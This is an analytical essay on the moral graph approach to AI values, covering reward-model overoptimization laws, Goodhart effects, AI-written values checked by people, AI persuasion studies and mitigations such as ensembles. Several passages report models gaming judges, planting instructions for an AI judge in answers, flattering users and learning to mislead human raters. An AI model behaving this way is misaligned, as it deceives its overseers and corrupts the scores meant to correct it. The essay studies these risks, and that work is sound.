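If an AI writes a value that people do not fully understand, their votes may be a poor guide to whether it is wise. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that people, or weaker AI systems under human supervision, could still evaluate such values. They cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels without copying all its mistakes.

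The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, and its score served as the ceiling. They measured how much of the gap between the small model and the ceiling the student had closed:

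share of the gap recovered = (student − small model) / (ceiling − small model)

If the small model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On reward modelling, where the task was to predict which chatbot answer people preferred, students typically recovered only about a tenth. Such a student would score 62% in the example above. The reward modelling result is more relevant because that task is much closer to what a wiser-than judge does, although the models are now several generations old.

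In other experiments, models have improved on the labels they learned from. Kaleido learned from GPT-4, but people preferred the largest version's lists of values to GPT-4's in 58.3% of comparisons. This may be partly because its lists were longer, averaging 8.3 items against 7.0. In the 2025 experiment with StackExchange votes, the models' judgments at first depended on length even more than the voters' choices did, but this dependence weakened with model size and training. A large wiser-than judge might similarly learn to avoid some of its raters' errors if enough of their other votes were right.

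Researchers could recognize these improvements because they had people's own judgments for comparison. They would have no such standard for a value that nobody has lived by, such as one written for a chatbot that advises hundreds of millions of people. To calculate how much of the gap a judge had recovered for such a value, they would need correct labels to set the ceiling, and nobody has the experience to supply them.

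## What happens when a system is optimized against the judge

When a developer uses a judge's scores to train a model or select its outputs, she favors the outputs that score highest, and the judge overrates an unusually large share of these.

### Why the highest scores contain the largest errors

Suppose a language model writes 100 values cards for the context "When motivation is an issue". Ten are wise and deserve a gold score of 2, while the other 90 deserve 0. The judge overrates one card in ten by 2 points, whether or not the card is wise, and scores the rest correctly, so its average error is 0.2 points.

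The developer keeps every card with a proxy score of at least 2, which includes all ten wise cards and the nine ordinary cards that the judge overrates. The average error among these 19 cards is 1.05 points, about five times the average for the full set, although the judge has not changed. Their average proxy score is 2.1 and their average gold score is 1.05, so half of the apparent improvement is error.

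*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a general formula for this effect. If gold scores and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero, then for an output with a given proxy score:

expected gold score = proxy score × variance of gold scores / (variance of gold scores + variance of errors)

If errors vary as much as gold scores do, an output with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. If the variance of the errors is three times as large, the expected gold score is 1. In both cases the expected gold score is lower than the proxy score, but it still rises with the proxy score. So independent errors of this kind can make optimization disappointing, but they can't explain why it would eventually do harm.

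### The rise and fall of the gold score

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured that harm in the same paper. Their gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and by reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself on the scores.

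The researchers measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which indicates how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from those of the policy it started as. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

They found that the gold score follows simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting policy's average gold score is 0, then:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

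reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

The number a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly the later decline pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimization. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
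| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The peak is at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. A developer who draws 100 answers gets 94% of the possible gain. If she draws 60,000, the proxy score keeps rising, but the answer she gets is slightly worse than with 100.

The last row uses the same number of draws as a real test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 to check its prediction. They had less success with the proxy scores, for which they found no satisfactory formula.

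The reinforcement learning formula declines more slowly. With the same a and b, it would peak at a d of about 55. But a and b differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same rise in score, so the slower decline does not make it safer. When the researchers compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. The reinforcement learning formula fails for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

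Some later accounts give a different formula. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) omits the logarithm from the law for reinforcement learning, which gives it the same shape as the law for best-of-n. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 10, the original formula predicts a gain of 5.4, while the version without the logarithm predicts a loss of 10. A developer who used the wrong formula with the original coefficients would stop optimizing much too early.

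Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they degraded less under optimization, and more training data also helped. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. Training on the same data four times made no difference. The moral graph trial produced at most 1,500 votes and 100 edges, so a wiser-than judge trained on them would fall below this threshold. The threshold may be lower today, since the proxies came from the GPT-3 series and a newer language model would have learned much more about values before being trained on any votes. But this is a guess, and nobody has measured a or b for a judge of values.

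How much this matters depends on how the judge is used. Choosing the highest-scoring of the trial's 85 cards is like best-of-n with n = 85, where d is about 1.9. With b = 0.2, that is short of the peak. If b were 0.5 because the judge had learned from so few votes, the peak would come at an n of about 6, and choosing from all 85 cards would go past it. An AI that can write new cards isn't limited to 85.

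Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the judge faster. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and both models are very small by current standards.

### Why the gold score turns down

Gao and his co-authors attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, where extra length no longer helps. A wiser-than judge that had learned to favour the longer card might likewise give its highest score to a 400-word card, which no participant would finish reading.

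A decline can also occur without unfamiliar outputs, if the judge's scores vary more for bad outputs than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for questions with a right answer. Suppose right answers have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few draws, the right answers usually win. With many draws, the best-scoring answer comes from the extreme end of one group or the other, and there the group with the larger spread has the advantage. The paper's estimate of the number of draws at which the wrong answers catch up is:

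n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

The same arithmetic applies to values if some cards are wise and others only sound wise. Say the judge's scores average 3 for the wise cards, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 2. If the developer compares one card of each kind, the wise one wins 91% of the time. By the formula, the top scores of the two kinds are equal at about 90 draws of each kind. Beyond that, the more cards she draws, the more likely she is to pick one that only sounds wise. So a judge that passes an ordinary test on pairs could still fail at choosing the best of many cards.

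This pattern seems plausible for values. A card like "Epistemic Humility" has specific items for the judge to assess, while a vague card's score may depend heavily on a few appealing words. But nobody has measured whether a judge's scores vary more for less wise cards.

Another cause, which the 2022 experiments could not show, is that a sufficiently capable policy might work out how the judge scores outputs and manipulate it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Wang and colleagues describe later cases in which a model tailored its formatting to a chatbot acting as judge, or planted instructions for the judge in its answer. A values card could in principle contain such an instruction too, since it is also text that a language model reads.

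### How much improvement the votes can support

The original experiments did not yield a clear formula for the effect of training set size. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

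Their theory starts from a very simple situation. There is a large collection of possible answers, each with a gold score drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a share p of the answers relevant. A policy sees the results of M comparisons and picks one relevant answer, without moving more than K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the scores. By their proof, its average gain over that starting policy is at most:

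gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

One half of the proof concerns K, the KL divergence. For a bell curve, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A gain of three standard deviations therefore requires K to be at least 4.5.

The other half concerns M, the number of comparisons. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gives an average result. At best, the policy finds the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve averages at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

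The table shows the bound when K is large enough not to matter, in standard deviations of the gold score:

| Comparisons (M) | Every answer relevant (p = 1) | One in ten relevant (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

With p = 1, going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 raises the limit by only about a third. The formula also gives the point where further optimization stops being useful because the votes contain no more information for the policy to use. With 100 comparisons, this point is K = 5.3, where the two parts of the limit are equal. Best-of-n reaches it when n is about 550.

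These are upper limits rather than forecasts. To show that a policy can come close, Aouad and his co-authors choose a small set of answers, compare every pair in it and then pick the best relevant one. For large M and K, this gets within a factor of √2 of the limit. Given enough comparisons, the result also holds when raters make random mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy.

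For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in which the gain grows with the square root of M accounted for 80.3%, and a straight line for 57.1%. A curve based on ln M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted this proxy slightly better than the predicted curve did (95.4% against 95.1%). The experiments strongly support the claim that returns to extra data diminish sharply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. They also used a model in place of people, so the law still needs to be tested with human preferences.

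The theory applies only partly to values because it treats every item as independent, so learning that curiosity is wiser than discipline reveals nothing about a card that nobody has compared. A wiser-than judge would read the cards' text, so it could score new ones. If it has learned why curiosity won, it might correctly give a high score to a new card about noticing what fascinates a child. But it might give the same score to a card that is merely warm if it has learned to favour warm language.

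The experiment depends on such generalization because no rater had compared answers to any of the 128 test prompts. Taken strictly, the theory implies that the proxies should have gained nothing on those prompts. The researchers treat p as a rough stand-in for how well comparisons carry over between prompts, but do not measure it. A judge that generalizes well could exceed the limits in the table.

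A judge that generalizes badly could do worse than the theory allows for. The theory's ideal proxy gives an average score to anything it has no information about, so optimizing against it leads to a plateau rather than a decline. But a language model gives every card a specific score, even when the votes don't support it. The decline begins when the optimizer finds cards that the judge scores highly without good reason.

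### When a few errors are enormous

Some quantities, such as wealth or the damage from earthquakes, have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but much more likely than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

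They proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better by the gold standard. For example, suppose the starting policy produces an output with a score above t with probability 1/t². A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a million outputs. A new policy behaves like the starting policy 99% of the time and produces one of these high-scoring outputs the other 1%. Its average score is higher by about 10 points or more, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is less than 0.1.

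The new policy could instead produce outputs that score above 100,000, but only once in 10,000 times. The average would rise by at least as much, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.001. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 50. So with heavy tails, a developer could see a large rise in the average score and a tiny KL divergence while nearly all the outputs were as good or bad as before.

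But if errors don't have heavy tails and are independent of the gold score, and the gold score has no upper limit, then loosening the constraint on KL divergence lets the gold score rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't independent of the gold score, so this result doesn't guarantee that ordinary reward models are safe.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the scores they sampled looked roughly like a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. They then searched for text with extremely high scores, but the best they found scored only about 1.9 points above the starting model's average, and the starting model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13. These models therefore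 did not seem vulnerable to the catastrophic form of the problem, though the test measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors.

The risk also depends on how the developer optimizes. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied distributions whose tails are described by a number θ, which is 2 for tails like a bell curve's and below 1 for heavy ones. They showed that under best-of-n, the score grows no faster than about (ln n) to the power 1/θ. For n = 1,000, this factor is 2.6 when θ is 2 and 48 when θ is 0.5. Best-of-n can select an extreme output only if it draws one, whereas reinforcement learning can make such an output common once training has come across it.

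A judge that gives only the probability that one value is wiser than another can't score any card above 100%. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents catastrophic overoptimization. Ordinary overoptimization is still possible, since a card can have a 99% probability of winning for the wrong reasons.

### Training without a separate judge

Direct preference optimization, the method behind the Meaning Alignment Institute's WiseLLama-8B, doesn't train a separate judge, so a developer might hope it avoids these problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether such methods also overoptimize. Because they have no separate proxy to train on a gold model's labels, the researchers measured how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers in comparisons.

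As the models moved away from their starting point, this share rose and then fell. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form without the logarithm that Raheja and Pochhi give, fitted about equally well, so the data do not clearly favour either formula for direct methods.

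The decline can also start early, sometimes before training has completed one pass through the data, according to Wang and colleagues. The models had learned to write longer answers, so the 2024 researchers tried correcting for length, but this did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to their starting point, relied more on length.

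These results matter for the moral graph because Klingefjord and colleagues suggested using the order of its values to generate pairs of answers. A developer could train a chatbot directly on those pairs without building a reward model. The chatbot would still learn from the same few edges, and it could learn whatever else distinguished the winning answers, including their style, instead of wisdom. The developer would also lose a useful warning sign, because she would have no separate score to compare with people's votes.

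Asking the judge to reason before it scores might not help either. Wang and colleagues report that reward models that reasoned first were more accurate than others on held-out tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once the researchers optimized a policy against these models.

### Two replies from the authors of the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons to expect less overoptimization with a moral graph. First, each value in the graph applies to a particular context. A model that follows the graph applies curiosity when a child lacks motivation and a different value when a parent is in distress. Because the context changes during a conversation, the model doesn't follow any single value for long, so it is less likely to push one too hard or apply it everywhere. They concede that overoptimization could still occur within a context.

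This works well against one kind of failure. A model whose only goal was to make children curious might turn an insulin injection into a guessing game. A graph with a separate context for medical needs would prevent that, provided the system recognized the context.

The reply is less convincing when the problem is an error in the judge. Contexts would stop one value from spreading, but a wiser-than judge would use the same model in every context, so if it favoured long cards, it would do so for homework, abortion and grief alike.

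Separating votes by context also leaves fewer votes for each one. Suppose 100 comparisons are divided evenly among ten contexts and teach the judge nothing outside their own context. The MIT formula then has p = 0.1, and the limit on the gain falls from 3.3 to 2.5 standard deviations. The votes stop providing information after fewer than 60 draws, instead of about 550. So within each context, the judge would support much less optimization than the size of the whole graph suggests. If votes do carry over between contexts, this loss is smaller, but the separation that the reply relies on is also reduced.

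A policy might influence which context applies. In the demonstration with the parent whose son refused his Ritalin, GPT-4 described the context from the conversation so far. If the judge gave higher scores in the context of distress, training might reward replies that make an ordinary question sound like a crisis, though no experiment has tested this.

Their other reply is that values, as they define them, are closer than goals or preferences to what people really care about. A better definition of values can narrow the gap between people's votes and what they intend, but a judge trained on a few votes will still predict people's votes imperfectly. The experiments by Gao and colleagues measure only this kind of prediction error, and it was enough to make the gold score fall.

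An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on which gap is larger. Let the variance of what people really care about be 1. Preferences miss it by an error with a variance of 1, and votes on values miss it by only 0.25. The judge adds an error of its own. If all the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the share of a high score that reflects what people care about is:

| Variance of the judge's own error | Judge of preferences | Judge of values |
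|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 67% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |

The better target makes a large difference with a good judge but little with a poor one, because most of the error then comes from the judge. Developers can also collect preferences far more cheaply than votes on values, so the judge of preferences might have less error of its own. If that error were 0.25, the judge of preferences would reach 44%, well ahead of a judge of values at 24%.

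Values may still be closer to what people care about than preferences are. Participants said that their cards represented them well, but they were judging cards they had helped to write, before any system had been optimized. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph. Nobody has compared how a judge of values and a judge of preferences hold up under the same amount of optimization.

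### What an overoptimized value might look like

No study has optimized cards or answers against a wiser-than judge, so any description of the result is conjecture. The closest evidence comes from chatbots optimized against imperfect scores. Wang and colleagues report in a review that answers grow longer during training as models pad them with repetition and empty phrases. They also report that models agree more with the user, even when the user is wrong, and that some models rewarded for careful reasoning produce loops of needless self-correction that look like deep thought.

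Similar pressure might produce a values card like this invented one, called "Whole-Hearted Learning." Its summary is "Hold curiosity, discipline and family in a living balance that honours the whole child." Its list includes moments when curiosity and discipline deepen each other, openings for everyone in the family to feel seen, and the wisdom to sense what each moment calls for.

This card sounds more comprehensive than "Igniting Curiosity". The definition of "wiser" lets a value win by balancing another value against other things that matter, and the new card is worded as if it does this. But it gives no guidance on when a parent should insist on homework and when to let the child follow an interest, and its last item is only an instruction to be wise. A parent who tried to live by it would probably go back to curiosity or discipline every evening at homework time.

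An overoptimized answer might have the same fault. If a parent asked how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework, the chatbot could praise the parent's care, weigh several values at length, change its mind partway through and end with a moving thought about growing up. A judge could detect many signs of wisdom in this answer, but it would contain no suggestion for what to do that evening.

The winning cards may also become more alike. Wang and colleagues describe direct preference optimization narrowing a model's answers to a small set of safe but not very useful ones. If a judge's base model favoured words about freedom, optimization might make some form of personal autonomy the wisest value for the homework scenario, an abortion and a dying parent. Each card could look sensible to the people voting on it, and only someone who read the winners from many contexts together would see the pattern.

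## Letting an AI propose values wiser than any a person wrote

Every value in the moral graph came from a person, with a chatbot's help. Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the graph may do poorly in situations where no human has yet become wise. They hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could extend the graph by writing new values and edges. People would check these additions directly or through weaker AI systems that people can check in turn. No published study has tried this.

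### One round, and the next

The proposal doesn't specify how the AI would choose which of its values to show people. Suppose it writes 100 cards for the context "When motivation is an issue". Having 15 people vote on each card would take 1,500 votes, as many as the whole trial could have produced. A wiser-than judge could instead compare each card with "Igniting Curiosity", the wisest value so far, and pick the one most likely to be wiser. A language model would then write a story about the change, 15 people would vote on it as in the trial, and a majority would be enough to add the edge to the graph. The AI would then write another 100 cards to improve on the new value.

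Fifteen votes on a single story could decide which value a chatbot follows, because a new value could rise very quickly. In the earlier example with four values, one edge from curiosity to a new value would put the new value first in the PageRank ranking, with 32% of the walker's time against 25% for curiosity. A bold setting of h would have a similar effect, because it would count curiosity's supporters as supporters of the new value too.

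The judge is already working outside its training data in the first round, since nobody has voted on any of the 100 cards, but one card in each comparison is still familiar. From the second round on, an AI has written both cards, and no voter has lived by either value. Each round also selects the highest-scoring card, which is more likely than most to be one the judge overrates.

If the developer never retrains the judge, the cards become less and less like those it learned from. Retraining it on the new edges would help, but the judge helped choose those edges. Suppose the wiser card is also the warmer one in 60 of the 100 original edges. The judge learns to favour warmth and always picks a candidate warmer than the current value. After voters approve 50 of its picks, the warmer card has won in 110 of 150 edges, or 73%, so the retrained judge will probably favour warmth even more.

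The developer could also train the judge on pairs that voters rejected. This would teach it about warm cards that people dislike, but not about the plainer cards the judge passed over, because no voter saw them.

### Why people might be able to check an AI's values

Recognizing a wiser value may be easier than inventing one. A mother whose son refuses to do his homework might never have thought to ask what he is avoiding, but she may see at once that asking is better than another lecture. Similarly, many people can follow a mathematical proof they could not have found.

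Klingefjord and colleagues also cite the trial as evidence that people could evaluate a stronger system's moral reasoning. Participants judged changes they had not lived through, and most accepted having their own value ranked below one that others had voted wiser.

This is encouraging, but the trial was much easier than the intended task. The wiser values came from other Americans who had answered the same three questions. Someone who accepts such a value over her own may still be unable to find a mistake in the reasoning of a system far more capable than she is.

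In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute named three conditions the proposal would have to meet. The moral reasoning behind new values must be hard to fake, so that the AI can't make an arbitrary change sound good. People must still be able to check the reasoning. Finally, a series of sound, checkable steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre moral graph.

### Could an AI make any change sound wise?

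The trial doesn't show how often participants would approve an arbitrary change, because Klingefjord and colleagues report no votes on stories about randomly chosen pairs.

There is better evidence on how well AI persuades people about policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for ten positions on UK policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the positions and did about eight hours of paid research. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with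 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Accuracy seemed to matter little. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

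The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results only partly carry over to judgments of wisdom. The models apparently persuaded people about policy by supplying many facts, in messages that averaged 294 words. A story about a parent who discovers curiosity contains few such facts. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same message length and speed as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. So an AI might have less of an advantage when it can only write a short story.

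The experiments also don't show that AI can make people accept any position at all. The debaters had chosen positions they expected to argue well, and the AI did not have to argue for the opposite ones. Even then, about half of the people who initially opposed a position did not change their minds.

But an AI that proposes values would only need to persuade most of a small group, not beat a debater. The group would have heard one side of the case, and many of them would never have considered the question before. In the policy experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

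Voters would also decide right after reading the story, when its effect is likely to be strongest. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the story's effect on voters fades in the same way, the graph would keep edges that many of them no longer supported, and later rounds would build on those edges.

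### Could people check the reasoning?

People may not check an argument even when they can. The closest evidence on moral questions comes from Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They gave people advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In one study, a language model supported its recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

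Voters on a moral graph might read more carefully, because their task is to judge the change. But if they reject only absurd reasoning, they will miss most counterfeit reasoning. Telling them an AI wrote the story may not help much. In another of the studies, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found the AI's advice just as persuasive.

Training a model for approval could make its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on scores that stand in for human judgments. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and ten minutes for each program.

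Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading questions (with one of the two reward models used for them) and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Models trained on correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, but developers can't train a model this way on values without a list of correct answers.

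Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On the reading questions, the reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only a short extract, which in about 86–88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When they repeated the training for one of the reading setups with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

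They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training an AI for approval can reward it for misleading people. But their results make the 2024 figures weak evidence about ordinary training.

The faulty setup may still be a useful comparison for values. The reward model had to score an argument without the passage that would have settled the question, much as a wiser-than judge would have to score an AI-written value without anyone's experience of living by it. Both have to go by how the text sounds. The results differ on what training on such scores would do. In the original experiment, people accepted more wrong answers, while the newer model failed to improve, though nobody tested whether its answers misled people.

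For some values, people could get the missing experience. A father could live by an AI-written value about homework for a month and find out whether he still needed the old one. Nobody could do this with a value for a chatbot that advises hundreds of millions of people. Weaker AI systems don't have this experience either, and in experiments so far they have been poor teachers of human preferences.

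People might also reject a value that is wiser. A value for such a chatbot might have to weigh small effects on very large numbers of people, as often happens in utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research in which people distrusted advisers who reasoned in a utilitarian way. If voters reject values for this reason, the AI's later proposals may move towards what people find comfortable instead of what is wise.

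### Could a series of good steps lead somewhere bizarre?

Suppose the judge and the voters together get each step right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The table shows how this chance falls as the chain gets longer.

| Steps | All right, if each is right 95% of the time | All right, if each is right 99% of the time |
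|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

Even 95% may be too high with only 15 voters per step. If everyone votes yes or no, a change that 60% of the public would reject has a 21% chance of winning a majority among 15 randomly chosen people. If the AI proposed ten such changes, each to a new group of 15, the chance of at least one passing would be 91%.

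A chain with one wrong step can still lead to wiser values, though. If each right step gains one point of wisdom and each wrong step loses one, 20 steps gain 18 points on average, so the last value is almost certainly wiser than the first.

Independent errors partly cancel out, because the new value is overrated at some steps and underrated at others. If the error at each step is typically about one point, the total error is typically about 4.5 points after 20 steps and 10 points after 100. A bias shared by every step doesn't cancel out. If the judge and the voters overrate every new card by one point because it is warmer than the last, the total error is 20 points after 20 steps and 100 points after 100. A step that seems to gain half a point then actually loses half a point. After 20 such steps the value is 10 points worse, although the voters approved every change. Adding more voters with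 the same bias would not reveal the problem.

If all 20 steps were either right together or wrong together, the chance that all were right would be 95%, far better than the 36% if the steps were independent. But in the other 5% of cases, every step would be wrong, and the chance that every step is right doesn't capture this danger.

The institute's condition also covers chains in which every step is sound. An AI could write 50 real improvements to values about personal freedom and none to values about duty. Every edge might be correct, but PageRank tends to give higher ranks to values at the top of long chains, so values about freedom would rise. The AI's choice of what to work on would then bias the graph.

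Comparing the first value directly with the last can catch some drift. Suppose a chain starts from "Igniting Curiosity". The advice to the parent on later cards is to follow the child's interests, then to let him set his own goals, then to trust him to decide when to work, and finally to treat homework as one option among many. Each change is small, and a story could present it as a clearer understanding of curiosity. But a parent who saw only the first and last cards might notice that the last one no longer helps get the homework done.

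If new voters preferred the first value to the last, the developer could look for the point where opinion changed. In a chain of 20 steps, she could compare the first value with the one halfway along, then keep halving the part that contains the change. The search would take at most five comparisons if opinion changed only once.

This check would miss a bias the new voters shared. It would also need a story about the change from the first value to the last, and that story could mislead the voters too.

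The check can't distinguish drift from progress either. The spectators at the 18th-century execution that Taylor describes would probably have found many of today's values bizarre. They might have needed to follow the arguments and discoveries in between to see the change as a gain. But an AI could also lead people to a bad value through a similar series of steps that each seem reasonable. If voters accepted every step but rejected the final value, the developer would have to decide whether the voters had caught a mistake or had not understood why the value was wiser.

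## Limiting the judge's errors and testing it

Researchers have tried several ways to limit the damage from a reward model's errors. They worked mostly with chatbot answers, and nobody appears to have applied the results to a wiser-than judge.

### Optimizing less

The simplest remedy is to optimize less against the judge. A developer can stop training early, sample fewer answers, or penalize the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. If an AI writes values cards and the judge picks one, the developer can limit how many cards the AI writes.

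The right limit depends on how many votes the judge learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recommends increasing the allowed KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to the context, the limit is 5.3 for 100 edges, 7.6 for 1,000 and 9.9 for 10,000. A judge that picks the best card could then choose from about 550 cards with 100 edges, and from about 54,000 with 10,000. A real judge might need a much lower limit, because the formula assumes that the judge never gives a high score without evidence.

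In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters. With a single judge, limiting the policy with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced how much the policy improved.

A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but doesn't correct the judge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers want the policy to move where the judge is right. Even a tight limit leaves room for a shortcut, since a judge that favours length can still pick the longest of ten cards. Staying close can also cause problems later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative initial training made reasoning models exploit their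 reward model more when training continued on new outputs.

A developer could stop training when people no longer prefer the newer outputs, instead of setting a limit in advance. This requires new votes throughout training. Checking 20 pairs at each of five points, with 15 votes per pair, would take 1,500 votes, the most the moral graph trial could have produced.

### Combining several judges

A developer can also train several judges, known as an ensemble, and combine their scores. She can take the average or, more pessimistically, the lowest score. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

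combined score = average − λ × variance of the judges' scores

The table applies these rules to three invented cards, with λ = 0.5. All the judges give "Igniting Curiosity" a score of 0 because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, the lowest of several scores is meaningless if the judges' scales have different zero points.

| Card | Scores from five judges | Average | Lowest | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
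| A sensible card | 1.6, 1.8, 1.5, 1.7, 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| A card one judge overrates | 1.0, 0.9, 4.5, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A 400-word card | 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Averaging the judges' scores puts the card that one judge overrates ahead of the sensible card. The two cautious rules correct this, but every rule still puts the 400-word card first, because all five judges rate it highly.

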